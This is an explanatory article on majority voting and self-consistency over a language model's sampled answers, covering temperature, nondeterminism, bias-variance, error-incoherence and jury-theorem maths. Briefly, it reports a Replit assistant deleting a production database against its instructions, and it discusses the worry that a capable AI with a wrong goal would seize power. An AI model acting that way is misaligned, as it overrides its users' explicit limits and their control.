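# Majority voting across sampled AI outputs, and whether the resulting coherence belongs to the model

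## Why one model gives different answers, and three things coherence can mean

Majority voting across sampled outputs produces one steady answer from a language model whose answers vary. A program asks the model the same question several times and returns the most common answer. A related method, best-of-n, samples several answers and uses a scorer to pick one. Engineers use both methods mainly to raise accuracy, but both also make the output more repeatable. Repeatability matters more when the model runs as an agent, meaning that its output triggers actions on a computer.

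Suppose an agent tidying a disk comes to an old file. Its harness, the software that prompts the model and carries out its output, queries the model five times about whether to delete the file. Three replies are "delete", one is "keep" and one is "move to archive". The harness counts the votes and deletes the file. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a real case of a harmful deletion, in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit wiped a production database although its instructions forbade this.

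The system looks decisive to someone who reads only the harness's final decision, and if the harness repeats the whole procedure, it will probably delete the file again. Yet the model gave three different replies to one question. Whether the steadiness belongs to the model or comes from counting the votes depends on why the replies differ and on what "steady" or "coherent" means.

### Sampling and the answer distribution

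A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the program then picks the next token by a weighted random choice, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

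p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A low temperature widens the gaps between probabilities and a high one narrows them. If the three replies about the file were single tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 at T = 1, the probabilities would be roughly 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09 at T = 0.5, and 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27 at T = 2. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so at that setting programs take the most probable token every time.

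Real answers contain many tokens, and each sampled token changes the probabilities of those after it, so one early word can lead a chain of reasoning towards or away from deletion. The probability that the model answers "delete" is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end in that answer. The answer distribution is the set of these probabilities for every possible answer to one fixed prompt, and the most probable answer is the mode. The weights, prompt and sampling settings determine this distribution, and chance determines only which answer the model gives in a particular run.

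When a model reasons at length before answering, nobody can read the distribution of its answers directly, so researchers estimate it by drawing samples. Five samples can't reliably distinguish a model that answers "delete" 60% of the time from one that does so 40% of the time, because the first will produce exactly three deletions in five runs about 35% of the time and the second about 23% of the time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study of how AI models fail, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) drew at least 30 samples per question. Even with that many, they found that the estimates were stable for a set of questions as a whole but not necessarily for any single question.

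A model's answers can vary widely. When researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, a two-option question about being disconnected, its answer switched between the options on almost every sample. They chose this extreme case because its variance was among the highest in their data.

### What temperature zero leaves in place

Even at temperature zero, a model on ordinary servers often gives different texts for the same prompt. The program takes the top token at every step, so the text should always be the same. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, reports 1,000 runs of one prompt ("Tell me about Richard Feynman") at temperature zero on a large Qwen3 model. The runs produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens and then differed in how they gave Feynman's birthplace, with 992 continuing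 "Queens, New York" and 8 "New York City".

The outputs differ because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions changes the last digits of the result. That order depends on how many requests the server handles together (the batch size), which varies with what other users are doing. When the engineers at Thinking Machines made the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding has a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8, so it matters most where no token has a clear lead.

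Agents show the same instability over whole tasks. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task. They set the temperature to zero except for reasoning models, which do not let users set it. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Four successes out of five give only 0.36, and all the models scored low. An agent that fails all five times gets a perfect 1, because the score measures only repeatability.

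Even with perfect arithmetic, temperature zero does not reliably return the most probable answer. Suppose a reply about the file can open with one of three words. The most likely opening has probability 0.4 and always leads to "keep". The other two have probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, and both always lead to "delete". At temperature zero the model answers "keep" every time, although "delete" has a total probability of 0.6. A majority vote over samples would usually return "delete".

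A model's answers can also depend on how a question is worded. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, point out that a model can have very different answer distributions for two questions with the same meaning, such as "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" They split a model's total uncertainty into sampling uncertainty, the spread of answers to one wording, and paraphrase uncertainty, the spread between wordings.

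Setting the temperature to zero can move variance from within wordings to between them without reducing the total. Suppose one wording of the file question gives "delete" with probability 0.55, an equivalent wording gives it with probability 0.45, and the only other reply is "keep". Count "delete" as 1 and "keep" as 0, and let each reply be a single token. With ordinary sampling, the variance within each wording is 0.2475 and the variance between the wordings is 0.0025. At temperature zero, the first wording always gives "delete" and the second always gives "keep", so the variance within wordings falls to 0, the variance between them rises to 0.25, and the total stays at 0.25. A tester who tries only one wording would see no variation in the model's answers.

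How much rewording a question affects accuracy depends on the kind of rewording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero on six multiple-choice benchmarks, altering the questions without changing the right answers. The most harmful word-level change (a category that includes typos and extra spaces) lowered Claude's accuracy by 6.49 points on average, while the most harmful paraphrase lowered it by 0.38. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 9.32 and 5.66 points. In the commercial models, more than a quarter of the variance in correctness was associated with the form of the prompt. That share is an upper bound because the study ran each version only once and could not separate the effect of form from ordinary noise between runs.

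*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), however, tested four newer models on 262 decision prompts and their paraphrases and found no statistically reliable shift in the models' choices. But those are overall rates, and flips in opposite directions could cancel out. A language model also wrote the paraphrases, as it did for *Brittlebench*, and Romanou and colleagues suspect that such rewrites standardise the language and so make questions easier. Fluent paraphrases are probably a milder test than users' typos.

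### Three senses of coherence

People call a system coherent for at least three different reasons, and a vote over repeated answers bears directly on only one of them.

Cross-sample consistency is how far repeated runs on the same task give the same result. The harness with its five votes improves this.

Cross-question consistency is how well the answers to different questions fit together when the questions are connected by logic or preference. A paraphrase is the simplest case, since two questions with the same meaning should get the same answer. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), a study of how language models compare entities, tests a slightly harder case by asking both which of two things is larger and which is smaller. Suppose a model always answers "the Danube" when asked which of two rivers is longer, and also when asked which is shorter. It has perfect cross-sample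 consistency on both questions, but its two answers contradict each other, and taking more votes on either question would not change them.

Coherence of purpose is how far a system's actions over time serve the same ends. This is different from repeatability. An agent might archive old files every morning to preserve them and empty the archive every evening to save space. Even if it did this on every run, making it perfectly repeatable, its actions would work against each other. Another agent, assigned to free disk space, may delete logs in one run and compress images in another, which is less repeatable but serves the same end both times. A steady purpose can also be unwelcome. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent and robust while pursuing goals that its user does not share.

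Coherence of purpose underlies an old worry about AI, that a very capable system with a single wrong goal would pursue it relentlessly and seize power along the way. In a 2023 essay, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein questioned the assumption that smarter systems are more coherent. He reported a small survey whose participants ranked the more intelligent animals, organisations and AI models as less coherent. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a later paper he co-wrote, replaced the survey's opinions with measurements of how models err.

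### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Their measure starts from a standard piece of statistics. Let y be the target, the result that a run ought to give, and let f be the result that a run actually gives, both as numbers. Let m be the average of f over many runs, and let E stand for averaging over those runs. Then

E[(y − f)²] = (y − m)² + E[(f − m)²]

The left side is the error. On the right, (y − m)² is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging many runs, and E[(f − m)²] is the variance, the error that comes from runs differing from that average. The two parts add up to the whole because y − f equals (y − m) + (m − f), and squaring that sum gives (y − m)², (m − f)² and a cross term, 2(y − m)(m − f). The cross term averages to zero because m is the mean of f across runs.

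Statisticians usually estimate these quantities by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model and vary the random draws. On their two knowledge benchmarks, they also vary the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance they report there includes some sensitivity to context as well as sampling noise.

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. For a set of questions, it is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. If the squared bias is 0.2 and the variance is 0.3, the error is 0.5 and the error-incoherence is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, so 60% of the error comes from runs disagreeing. Variance is also the part of the error that averaging over samples reduces, as a pooling experiment in the same paper confirmed.

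The score measures what fraction of the error is variance, not how large the error is. Suppose a single question is scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the target is 1, and q is the share of runs that get it right. The error is then 1 − q, which is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − q)², and the variance, q(1 − q). Dividing the variance by the error gives a score of q.

| Share of runs with the right answer | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
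|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A model that almost never errs scores close to 1 on incoherence, because its rare mistakes are departures from its normal behaviour. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0. The word "incoherence" is easy to misread because in everyday speech the nearly perfect model is the coherent one. Researchers also dispute how much any such score reveals about danger. Hägele and colleagues say they care more about what errors look like than how often they occur.

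The exact match between the score and the success rate holds for a single right-or-wrong result, such as one unit test in the paper's coding experiments. It does not carry over unchanged to the main multiple-choice results, where the models state probabilities for each option and the paper uses a logarithmic measure of error. Under that measure too, a model can have less error than another but higher error-incoherence.

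Measuring bias also requires a standard of correctness, which multiple-choice questions and unit tests provide. The open-ended safety questions had no answer key, so Hägele and colleagues could measure only how widely the answers varied. Likewise, the agent's five replies about its old file are enough to show variance, but nobody can work out the bias until somebody decides whether the file was worth keeping.

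## How a majority vote turns varying answers into a stable one

The harness that counted five replies about an old file was using self-consistency, a widely used way of voting over a model's samples. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* to get more reasoning problems right. Voting improves both accuracy and repeatability because it favours the answer the model gives most often.

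### The procedure

Self-consistency takes four steps:

1. Write a prompt that leads the model to reason before it answers. Wang and colleagues put a few worked examples, with the reasoning written out, in front of each question.
2. Sample m outputs from this one prompt, with the temperature above zero so that the chains of reasoning differ.
3. Extract the final answer from each output and set the reasoning aside. For arithmetic, a program takes the first number after the words "The answer is".
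4. Count how often each answer occurs and return the most frequent one.

If a_i is the final answer of output i, the method returns

â = arg max_a Σ_i 1(a_i = a), with i running from 1 to m

The term 1(a_i = a) equals 1 when output i ends in answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for a. The arg max picks the answer with the most votes. An answer can win with fewer than half the votes if the rest are split, so this "majority vote" is strictly a plurality vote.

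In one problem from the 2022 paper, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, answered 40 at temperature zero because its reasoning left out the last 15 miles. Two sampled outputs gave the right answer, 25. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other put the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. The vote counts only final answers, so both count equally for 25, as would an output that reached 25 through faulty reasoning.

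The program needs a way to check whether two answers are the same. That's easy with numbers and option letters, and it works for the file agent as long as every reply amounts to "delete", "keep" or "move to archive". Essays would need a further rule for deciding when two texts agree.

### Accuracy gains in 2022

Wang and colleagues tested four language models on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic puzzles. They drew 40 outputs per question, took the vote and repeated the whole procedure ten times. For comparison they used greedy decoding, another name for running the model at temperature zero. These are the results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems:

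| Model | Greedy decoding | Vote over 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

Gains were smaller on many other tasks. Voting raised PaLM's score from 79.0% to 80.7% on a commonsense benchmark, and UL2 scored zero on a puzzle about joining the last letters of words, with or without voting. Most of the benefit came from the first five or ten samples.

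A plain majority vote was about as accurate as more elaborate methods. Weighting each of PaLM's votes by the length-adjusted probability of the whole output gave 74.1% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for the unweighted vote. The weights made little difference because the model assigned similar adjusted probabilities to its right and wrong outputs.

Sampling is a better source of varied answers than shuffling the prompt. With LaMDA, Wang and colleagues put the prompt's worked examples in 40 different orders, decoded greedily each time and took a majority vote. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 17.1% to 19.2%, while voting over sampled answers raised it to 27.7%.

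Across the ten repetitions, the standard deviation of the voted accuracy was at most half a point on every task. This measures only the stability of overall accuracy. Individual answers could still change from one repetition to the next if the changes roughly balanced out.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. On AQuA, another maths benchmark, UL2 scored 23.6% with greedy decoding, an average of 19.7% with one random sample, and 25.3% with a vote over ten samples. The vote therefore gained 1.7 points over greedy decoding but 5.6 over a typical sample. Later studies usually compare with a typical sample, so their gains can't be compared directly with those from 2022.

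### What voting still adds for reasoning models

Developers now train models to reason at length before answering, and a single output from such a model often includes checks and corrections. That could leave fewer errors for a majority vote to correct.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, measured how much several open reasoning models still gain from voting. They generated 4,096 complete outputs for each problem, drew 512 of them at random, took the majority vote, and averaged the results over 64 such draws. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, ran a smaller test on Google's Gemini 2.5 models. A second model, rather than a vote-counting program, read the samples and picked the consensus answer. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is an easier set of maths problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with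 four options each.

| Study | Model and benchmark | One sample | Pooled answer | Samples pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 512 |
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 512 |
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 512 |
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, GPQA Diamond | 68.9% | 72.2% | 512 |
| Loo | Gemini 2.5 Pro, MATH-500 | 98% | 99.6% | 15 |

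Voting still helps on hard competition problems. On HMMT 2025, it removed about two thirds of GPT-OSS-120B's errors, though the 14-point gain amounts to about four of the set's 30 problems. On GPQA Diamond, it removed only about a tenth of Qwen3-32B's errors. Voting also takes a lot of computation. Fu and colleagues report that raising a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025 took 100 million extra tokens.

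Loo concludes that voting has become wasteful for strong models, which is hard to dispute for problems that a model already solves 98% of the time. The study is weak evidence for any broader claim. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA from voting across 20 samples, a difference of one question out of 250.

Percentage-point gains can understate how much voting helps models that are already accurate. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that going from one sample to eight on MATH-500 added 1.1 percentage points for four reasoning models and 3.5 for four models without reasoning. But the reasoning models had far fewer errors to begin with, and voting removed about the same share of errors in both groups, 25.0% and 24.9%. On the other four benchmarks, voting removed a larger share for the reasoning models, 16.3% against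 9.1%.

All these measurements come from models released in 2025. They suggest that reasoning has reduced the number of questions on which voting can help, but that voting still has some use on the rest.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about juries that accounts for much of this pattern. Suppose n people vote on a question with two possible answers, where n is odd so that there are no ties. Each is right with probability p, and the votes are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

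P_n = Σ_k C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If p is above 1/2, P_n rises with every pair of added voters and approaches 1. If p is below 1/2, P_n falls towards 0, and if p is exactly 1/2, P_n stays at 1/2.

To see why, start with an odd number of voters, n = 2m − 1, and add two more. The two newcomers can change the result only if the majority was ahead by a single vote. Either the right answer led by one and both newcomers are wrong, or the wrong answer led by one and both are right. Subtracting the first probability from the second gives

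P_(n+2) − P_n = C(2m − 1, m) p^m (1 − p)^m (2p − 1)

Every factor on the right is positive except possibly the last, which is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it. With p = 0.6, going from one voter to three adds 0.048 and from three to five adds about 0.035, so P_5 is about 0.683.

The theorem applies to a language model if each sample is treated as a voter. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows that as the number of votes grows, accuracy on a benchmark of two-outcome questions approaches the share of questions on which a single sample is right more than half the time, plus half the share on which it is right exactly half the time.

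This casts doubt on Loo's explanation of why Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 declined slightly beyond 15 samples. Loo attributes the decline to occasional wrong answers on problems the model usually solves, but with a simple vote count, more samples would make the right answer to those problems more likely to win. The decline could instead come from the model that picked the consensus, from chance, or from problems on which the usual answer is wrong.

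### Why the samples count as independent

Human jurors read the same newspapers and talk to each other, so their votes are seldom independent. Samples from a model are more easily independent, because each run on a fixed prompt draws from the same answer distribution with its own random numbers. Someone who already knew the distribution would learn nothing about the second reply from seeing the first.

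Samples from one model can be independent on a single question even though they share the model's blind spots. The blind spots are already part of the answer distribution. They may make "delete" far too probable, but they don't make one draw depend on another. They do link errors across different questions, where one weakness can spoil many votes. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) separated the two kinds of dependence in published logs of repeated attempts and found the dependence within a problem to be near zero.

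A harness can still make the samples depend on one another. If it shows the model its earlier replies, later replies may follow them. If it branches several outputs from one shared opening, they all inherit any mistakes in it. At temperature zero the samples are nearly identical, so a vote adds little to the first one.

### What the vote converges on

Because the samples are independent, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability as the number of samples grows. The most probable answer therefore eventually wins, whether or not it is correct.

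Suppose the model can give only two answers about the file, "delete" with probability 0.6 and "keep" with probability 0.4. Condorcet's formula gives the probability P_n that a vote of n samples returns "delete". The probability that two separate votes agree, either both on "delete" or both on "keep", is P_n² + (1 − P_n)².

| Samples per vote | Vote returns "delete" | Two separate votes agree |
|---|---|---|
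| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 5 | 68% | 57% |
| 25 | 85% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 96% |

Cross-sample consistency has gone from little better than a coin toss to near certainty, but the model has not changed, and its 101st reply is still "keep" with probability 0.4. Voting over five samples, as in the original example, helps surprisingly little, since two runs of that harness would contradict each other 43% of the time.

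A vote over five samples picks "delete" somewhat more often if the other 40% is split equally between "keep" and "move to archive". "Delete" can then tie with only two votes, when the other answers get two and one. With ties settled at random, it wins about 77% of the time instead of 68%.

What matters is the gap between the mode and the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound for any number of possible answers. If A is that number, g is the gap in probability and K is the number of samples, the vote returns the mode with probability at least

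1 − (A − 1) e^(−K g² / 2)

The bound is cautious. With two answers, a gap of 0.2 and 101 samples, it guarantees that the vote returns the mode at least 87% of the time, while the true figure is 98%. But it correctly implies that the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the samples. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that this inverse-square dependence is unavoidable in the worst case. Under a normal approximation, the vote needs about 65 samples to return the mode 95% of the time when the split is 60–40, and about 6,800 when it is 51–49.

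Bay and Yearick conclude that a vote settles within a few dozen samples. That may be true of a benchmark average, where most questions have a clear favourite, but it can't be true of a question whose top two answers are nearly tied. *Best-of-∞* (2025), a paper on majority voting, accounts for such differences by using a statistical measure of evidence to decide how long to keep sampling each question.

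The results of Fu and colleagues show how stable a large vote can be. GPT-OSS-120B's voted accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 64 repetitions, was 96.7%, which equals 29 right answers out of 30. The simplest explanation is that the vote got the same 29 questions right almost every time, although single samples averaged only 91.9%. The repetitions reused outputs from one stock of 4,096, which would make them a little more alike than fresh samples.

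Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested stability more directly. They took a majority vote over 16 samples from each of three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. They then drew eight more samples from the same model and replaced the winning answer if enough of the new samples agreed on a different one. When they required seven or eight to agree, they never replaced an answer. Even when they required only five, the new samples usually confirmed the original vote.

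A vote can settle on the most likely answer to a prompt, but that answer can still change with the wording. Two wordings of the file question gave "delete" probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. A large enough vote returns "delete" for the first and "keep" for the second, just as temperature zero does.

### When the mode is wrong

When there are more than two possible answers, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% evenly over 14 different wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets 5%, so a vote over many samples is almost always right. If instead one wrong answer gets 40% and the others share the remaining 30%, a single sample is still right 30% of the time, but a vote over many samples is almost always wrong.

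Wang and colleagues relied on the first situation. They assumed that reasoning can go wrong in many ways, so correct chains of reasoning agree on their final answer more than incorrect ones do. This assumption holds less well for reasoning models. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide in two Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a reasoning stage using the same weights. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the rate was 0.38 without reasoning and 0.51 with it. The rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks.

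But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. So a wrong answer from a reasoning model is more likely to win the vote, but there are fewer problems on which a wrong answer can win.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested majority voting on questions where the most common answer was often wrong. Two small models without special reasoning training answered each GPQA Diamond question 64 times. Voting raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B. Yet on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, the vote was less likely to be right than a single sample. On the worst question, voting lowered Qwen's chance of a right answer by 47 percentage points.

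These results are compatible because voting can raise accuracy on some questions by more than it can lower it on others. If the model gets a question right 10% of the time, voting can lower accuracy on it by at most 10 points. If the model gets a question right 45% of the time and the right answer is its most common one, voting can raise accuracy by 55 points. A weak model on a hard test faces many questions of the first kind, but gains on a few of the second kind can outweigh those losses in the average. The Llama figures warrant some caution because guessing among four options would score 25%.

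Agreement between samples is an unreliable sign of correctness. On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues found that votes with a larger winning share were more often right, and suggested using the share as a measure of confidence. Bahuguna found the opposite for Llama, whose winning answers were right less often on the questions with the highest agreement (28.6%) than on those with low agreement. Qwen's winning answers were right on 52.5% of the questions with the highest agreement.

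Ma and Zhang found a different pattern on competition problems. When the original vote was wrong, the eight extra samples most often failed to agree on any answer, which suggests that the wrong answer was a weak favourite among scattered answers rather than a consistent mistake. The question format may explain part of the difference. With four options, wrong answers have little room to scatter, and a model's bias toward a position in the list can create agreement by itself. Althoubi cites a test by Ding in which reordering the options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%.

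A vote also cannot return an answer that no sample contains. Ma and Zhang's votes were right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 samples was right 87.7% of the time. The right answer was therefore among the samples but outvoted in 43% of the wrong votes. It was missing from every sample in the other 57%, so no method of choosing among those samples could have found it.

### Averaging probabilities instead of counting votes

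A program can also pool samples by averaging them, which affects bias and variance differently. Hägele and colleagues used averaging in the pooling experiment that confirmed the fall in variance. They asked o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, to state a probability for each option in a GPQA question instead of choosing one, and drew 320 samples per question. They averaged the probabilities over pools of E samples and measured how much ten such pools differed from one another. The pools shared no samples, so E could be at most 32.

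The variance between pools fell in proportion to 1/E and the bias did not change, as statistical theory predicts. If each of E independent samples has variance V, their sum has variance E × V. Dividing the sum by E divides its variance by E², which leaves V/E. Averaging does not change the mean, so the bias stays the same. If samples on the same question had a correlation r, the variance would instead level off near r × V. The steady fall up to 32 samples is therefore further evidence that the samples are close to independent.

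With the bias fixed and the variance shrinking, error-incoherence has to fall. But the experiment averaged probabilities and did not count votes, and a vote does not leave the bias alone. To compare them, take the two-answer case again, with one answer at probability 0.6. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and pool 25 samples. (The squared-error measure in the paper adds up over the options, which would double the first three columns here and leave the last as it is.)

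| | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The 0.6 answer is wrong** | | | | |
| One sample | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average of 25 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Vote of 25 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| **The 0.6 answer is right** | | | | |
| One sample | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average of 25 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Vote of 25 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

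When the more common answer is wrong, averaging removes nearly all the variance and reduces the error from 0.60 to 0.37, while voting doubles the squared bias and raises the error to 0.85. Both methods lower error-incoherence, so someone who saw only that score would think both had improved the system in the same way. The voting system fails consistently, as a system with a fixed wrong aim would, although the underlying model still gives the right answer in 40% of its samples. The extra bias comes from applying a majority vote to samples that favour the wrong answer.

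When the more common answer is right, voting cuts the error from 0.40 to 0.15 but raises error-incoherence from 0.60 to 0.85, because the remaining mistakes are rare exceptions. Across the two questions in the table, voting leaves the total error at exactly 1.0, since the gain on one cancels the loss on the other. But their joint error-incoherence, which is total variance divided by total error, falls from 0.48 to 0.26.

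A harness that averages probabilities must still decide whether to delete or keep a file. It can take the option with the highest average, but that is choosing a winner again, and with enough samples it will return the same option every time, right or wrong. That option may differ from the one a vote would return. If two samples give "delete" a probability of 0.55 and a third gives it 0.05, "delete" wins the vote by two to one, but its average probability is only 0.38, so averaging favors "keep".

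The 1/E rule also fails for decisions of this kind. With 25 samples it predicts a variance of about 0.01, but the vote's variance is still 0.13. The vote's variance eventually falls exponentially, but in this example it takes a few hundred samples to drop below the average's. If a harness draws only a handful of samples per decision, its decisions will be much less steady than the pooling experiment suggests.

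## What the comparison with human crowds gets right and wrong

Majority voting over a model's samples resembles the wisdom of crowds, in which the average of many people's estimates tends to beat most of the individual estimates. Both methods rely on errors canceling out. But voting over samples is limited in how much it can correct because every sample comes from the same model, whereas people in a crowd know different things and make different mistakes.

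### Galton's ox

In 1906, visitors to a livestock show in the west of England could pay sixpence to guess an ox's weight after slaughter and dressing. The scientist Francis Galton collected all 800 tickets. The mean guess was 1,197 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198 (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018, *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*).

The guesses that were too high made up for those that were too low. If x_i is the guess of person i, x̄ is the mean guess and t is the true weight, then

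(x̄ − t)² = mean of (x_i − t)² − mean of (x_i − x̄)²

The crowd's squared error equals its average member's squared error minus the spread of the guesses. This is the same split into bias and variance, with people in place of runs. If one visitor guesses 1,150 pounds and another guesses 1,250, each is off by about 50 pounds, but their average is off by only 2. If both guess 1,250, the spread is zero and their average is also off by about 50 pounds.

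When a crowd's guesses are averaged, errors that differ between people can cancel out, but an error that everyone makes remains. Van Dolder and van den Assem studied about 1.2 million guesses from three competitions at Dutch casinos, where players estimated the number of objects in a large transparent container. In 2013 the crowd's geometric mean (an average taken on a logarithmic scale) was 19% too low but closer than 90% of the guesses. In 2015 it was 86% too high, and about half of the guesses were closer.

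But crowds usually help. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* reports an online experiment with 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas. Across all the questions combined, the crowd did better than its average member.

### One person asked repeatedly

Sampling a model many times is more like asking one person many times than asking a crowd. In 2008, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess at each. Averaging a person's two guesses improved accuracy, though less than averaging guesses from different people. Steegen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 and also found that the average was more accurate than either guess alone.

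How people make the second guess matters. In 2009 Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig had participants estimate the dates of historical events twice. Some just guessed again, which added little knowledge or diversity, according to the blog Boing Boing (2009). Others had to assume their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and make a new estimate from different assumptions. This second method made averaging the two estimates more useful.

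In the casino data, about 60,000 players a year guessed more than once. In 2013 the mean squared error, on a logarithmic scale, was 3.12 for first guesses, 2.73 for second guesses and 2.47 for the average of the two. But even the average of ten guesses from one player was less accurate than the average of two guesses from different players. Part of the benefit came from learning, since later guesses tended to be better. After van Dolder and van den Assem removed that effect by putting each player's guesses in random order, averaging five guesses from one player was as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.34 to 1.41 players, and averaging ten was as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.43 to 1.49.

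The gain levels off because a person's guesses share that person's bias. Write the error of guess j by person i as

x_ij = μ + u_i + v_ij

Here μ is the bias of the whole population, u_i is the person's own bias and v_ij is random noise. Let τ² be the variance of the personal biases and σ² the variance of the noise. The average of k guesses from one person has an expected squared error of μ² + τ² + σ²/k. The average of single guesses from T people has an expected squared error of μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T. When k is very large, σ²/k vanishes, and the two errors are equal if

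T = 1 + σ²/τ²

In the casino data τ² was about twice σ², so unlimited guesses from one player were worth about one and a half players.

Averaging a player's first two guesses reduced the squared error by 16–18% when the player entered them together and by about 30% when they were more than five weeks apart. With the longer gap, the correlation between the two guesses fell from above 0.8 to about 0.5. Players chose when to guess, so the delay may not have caused the difference. The 2014 replication found no benefit from delay.

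Any benefit from waiting between guesses probably comes from people forgetting their first guess and the thinking behind it. A model queried in separate runs has no memory of its earlier replies, so it is already like a person who has forgotten every previous answer. Waiting five weeks between runs would add nothing, because the model's weights would be the same.

### Independent samples with shared errors

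Samples from one model are independent on a single question, but researchers report that their errors are strongly correlated. Both are true because the correlation appears only across many questions.

Suppose a model gets half the questions on a test right 90% of the time and the other half right 10% of the time. Someone who doesn't know which half a question belongs to can learn a lot about the second sample from the first, because a right answer suggests that the question is easy. The second sample is right with probability 0.82 if the first is right and 0.18 if the first is wrong, which gives a correlation of 0.64 across the whole test. The first sample adds no information about the second for someone who already knows which half the question is in. Voting raises accuracy on the easy half by as much as it lowers accuracy on the hard half, so overall accuracy stays at 50%.

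Statisticians can turn this correlation into an effective sample size, the number of fully independent votes that would be worth as much. Let V be the variance of one vote's error across questions, and let r be the correlation between the errors of two votes. The average of N votes has variance V(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. An average of N_eff independent votes would have variance V/N_eff. Setting these equal gives

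N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With eight votes and r = 0.3, the formula gives 8/3.1, or about 2.6. More votes can't raise this above 1/r, or about 3.3. The formula also fits the casino players. There r is τ²/(τ² + σ²), or about two thirds, so five guesses from one player should be worth 1.36 players and ten should be worth 1.43, close to the measured values.

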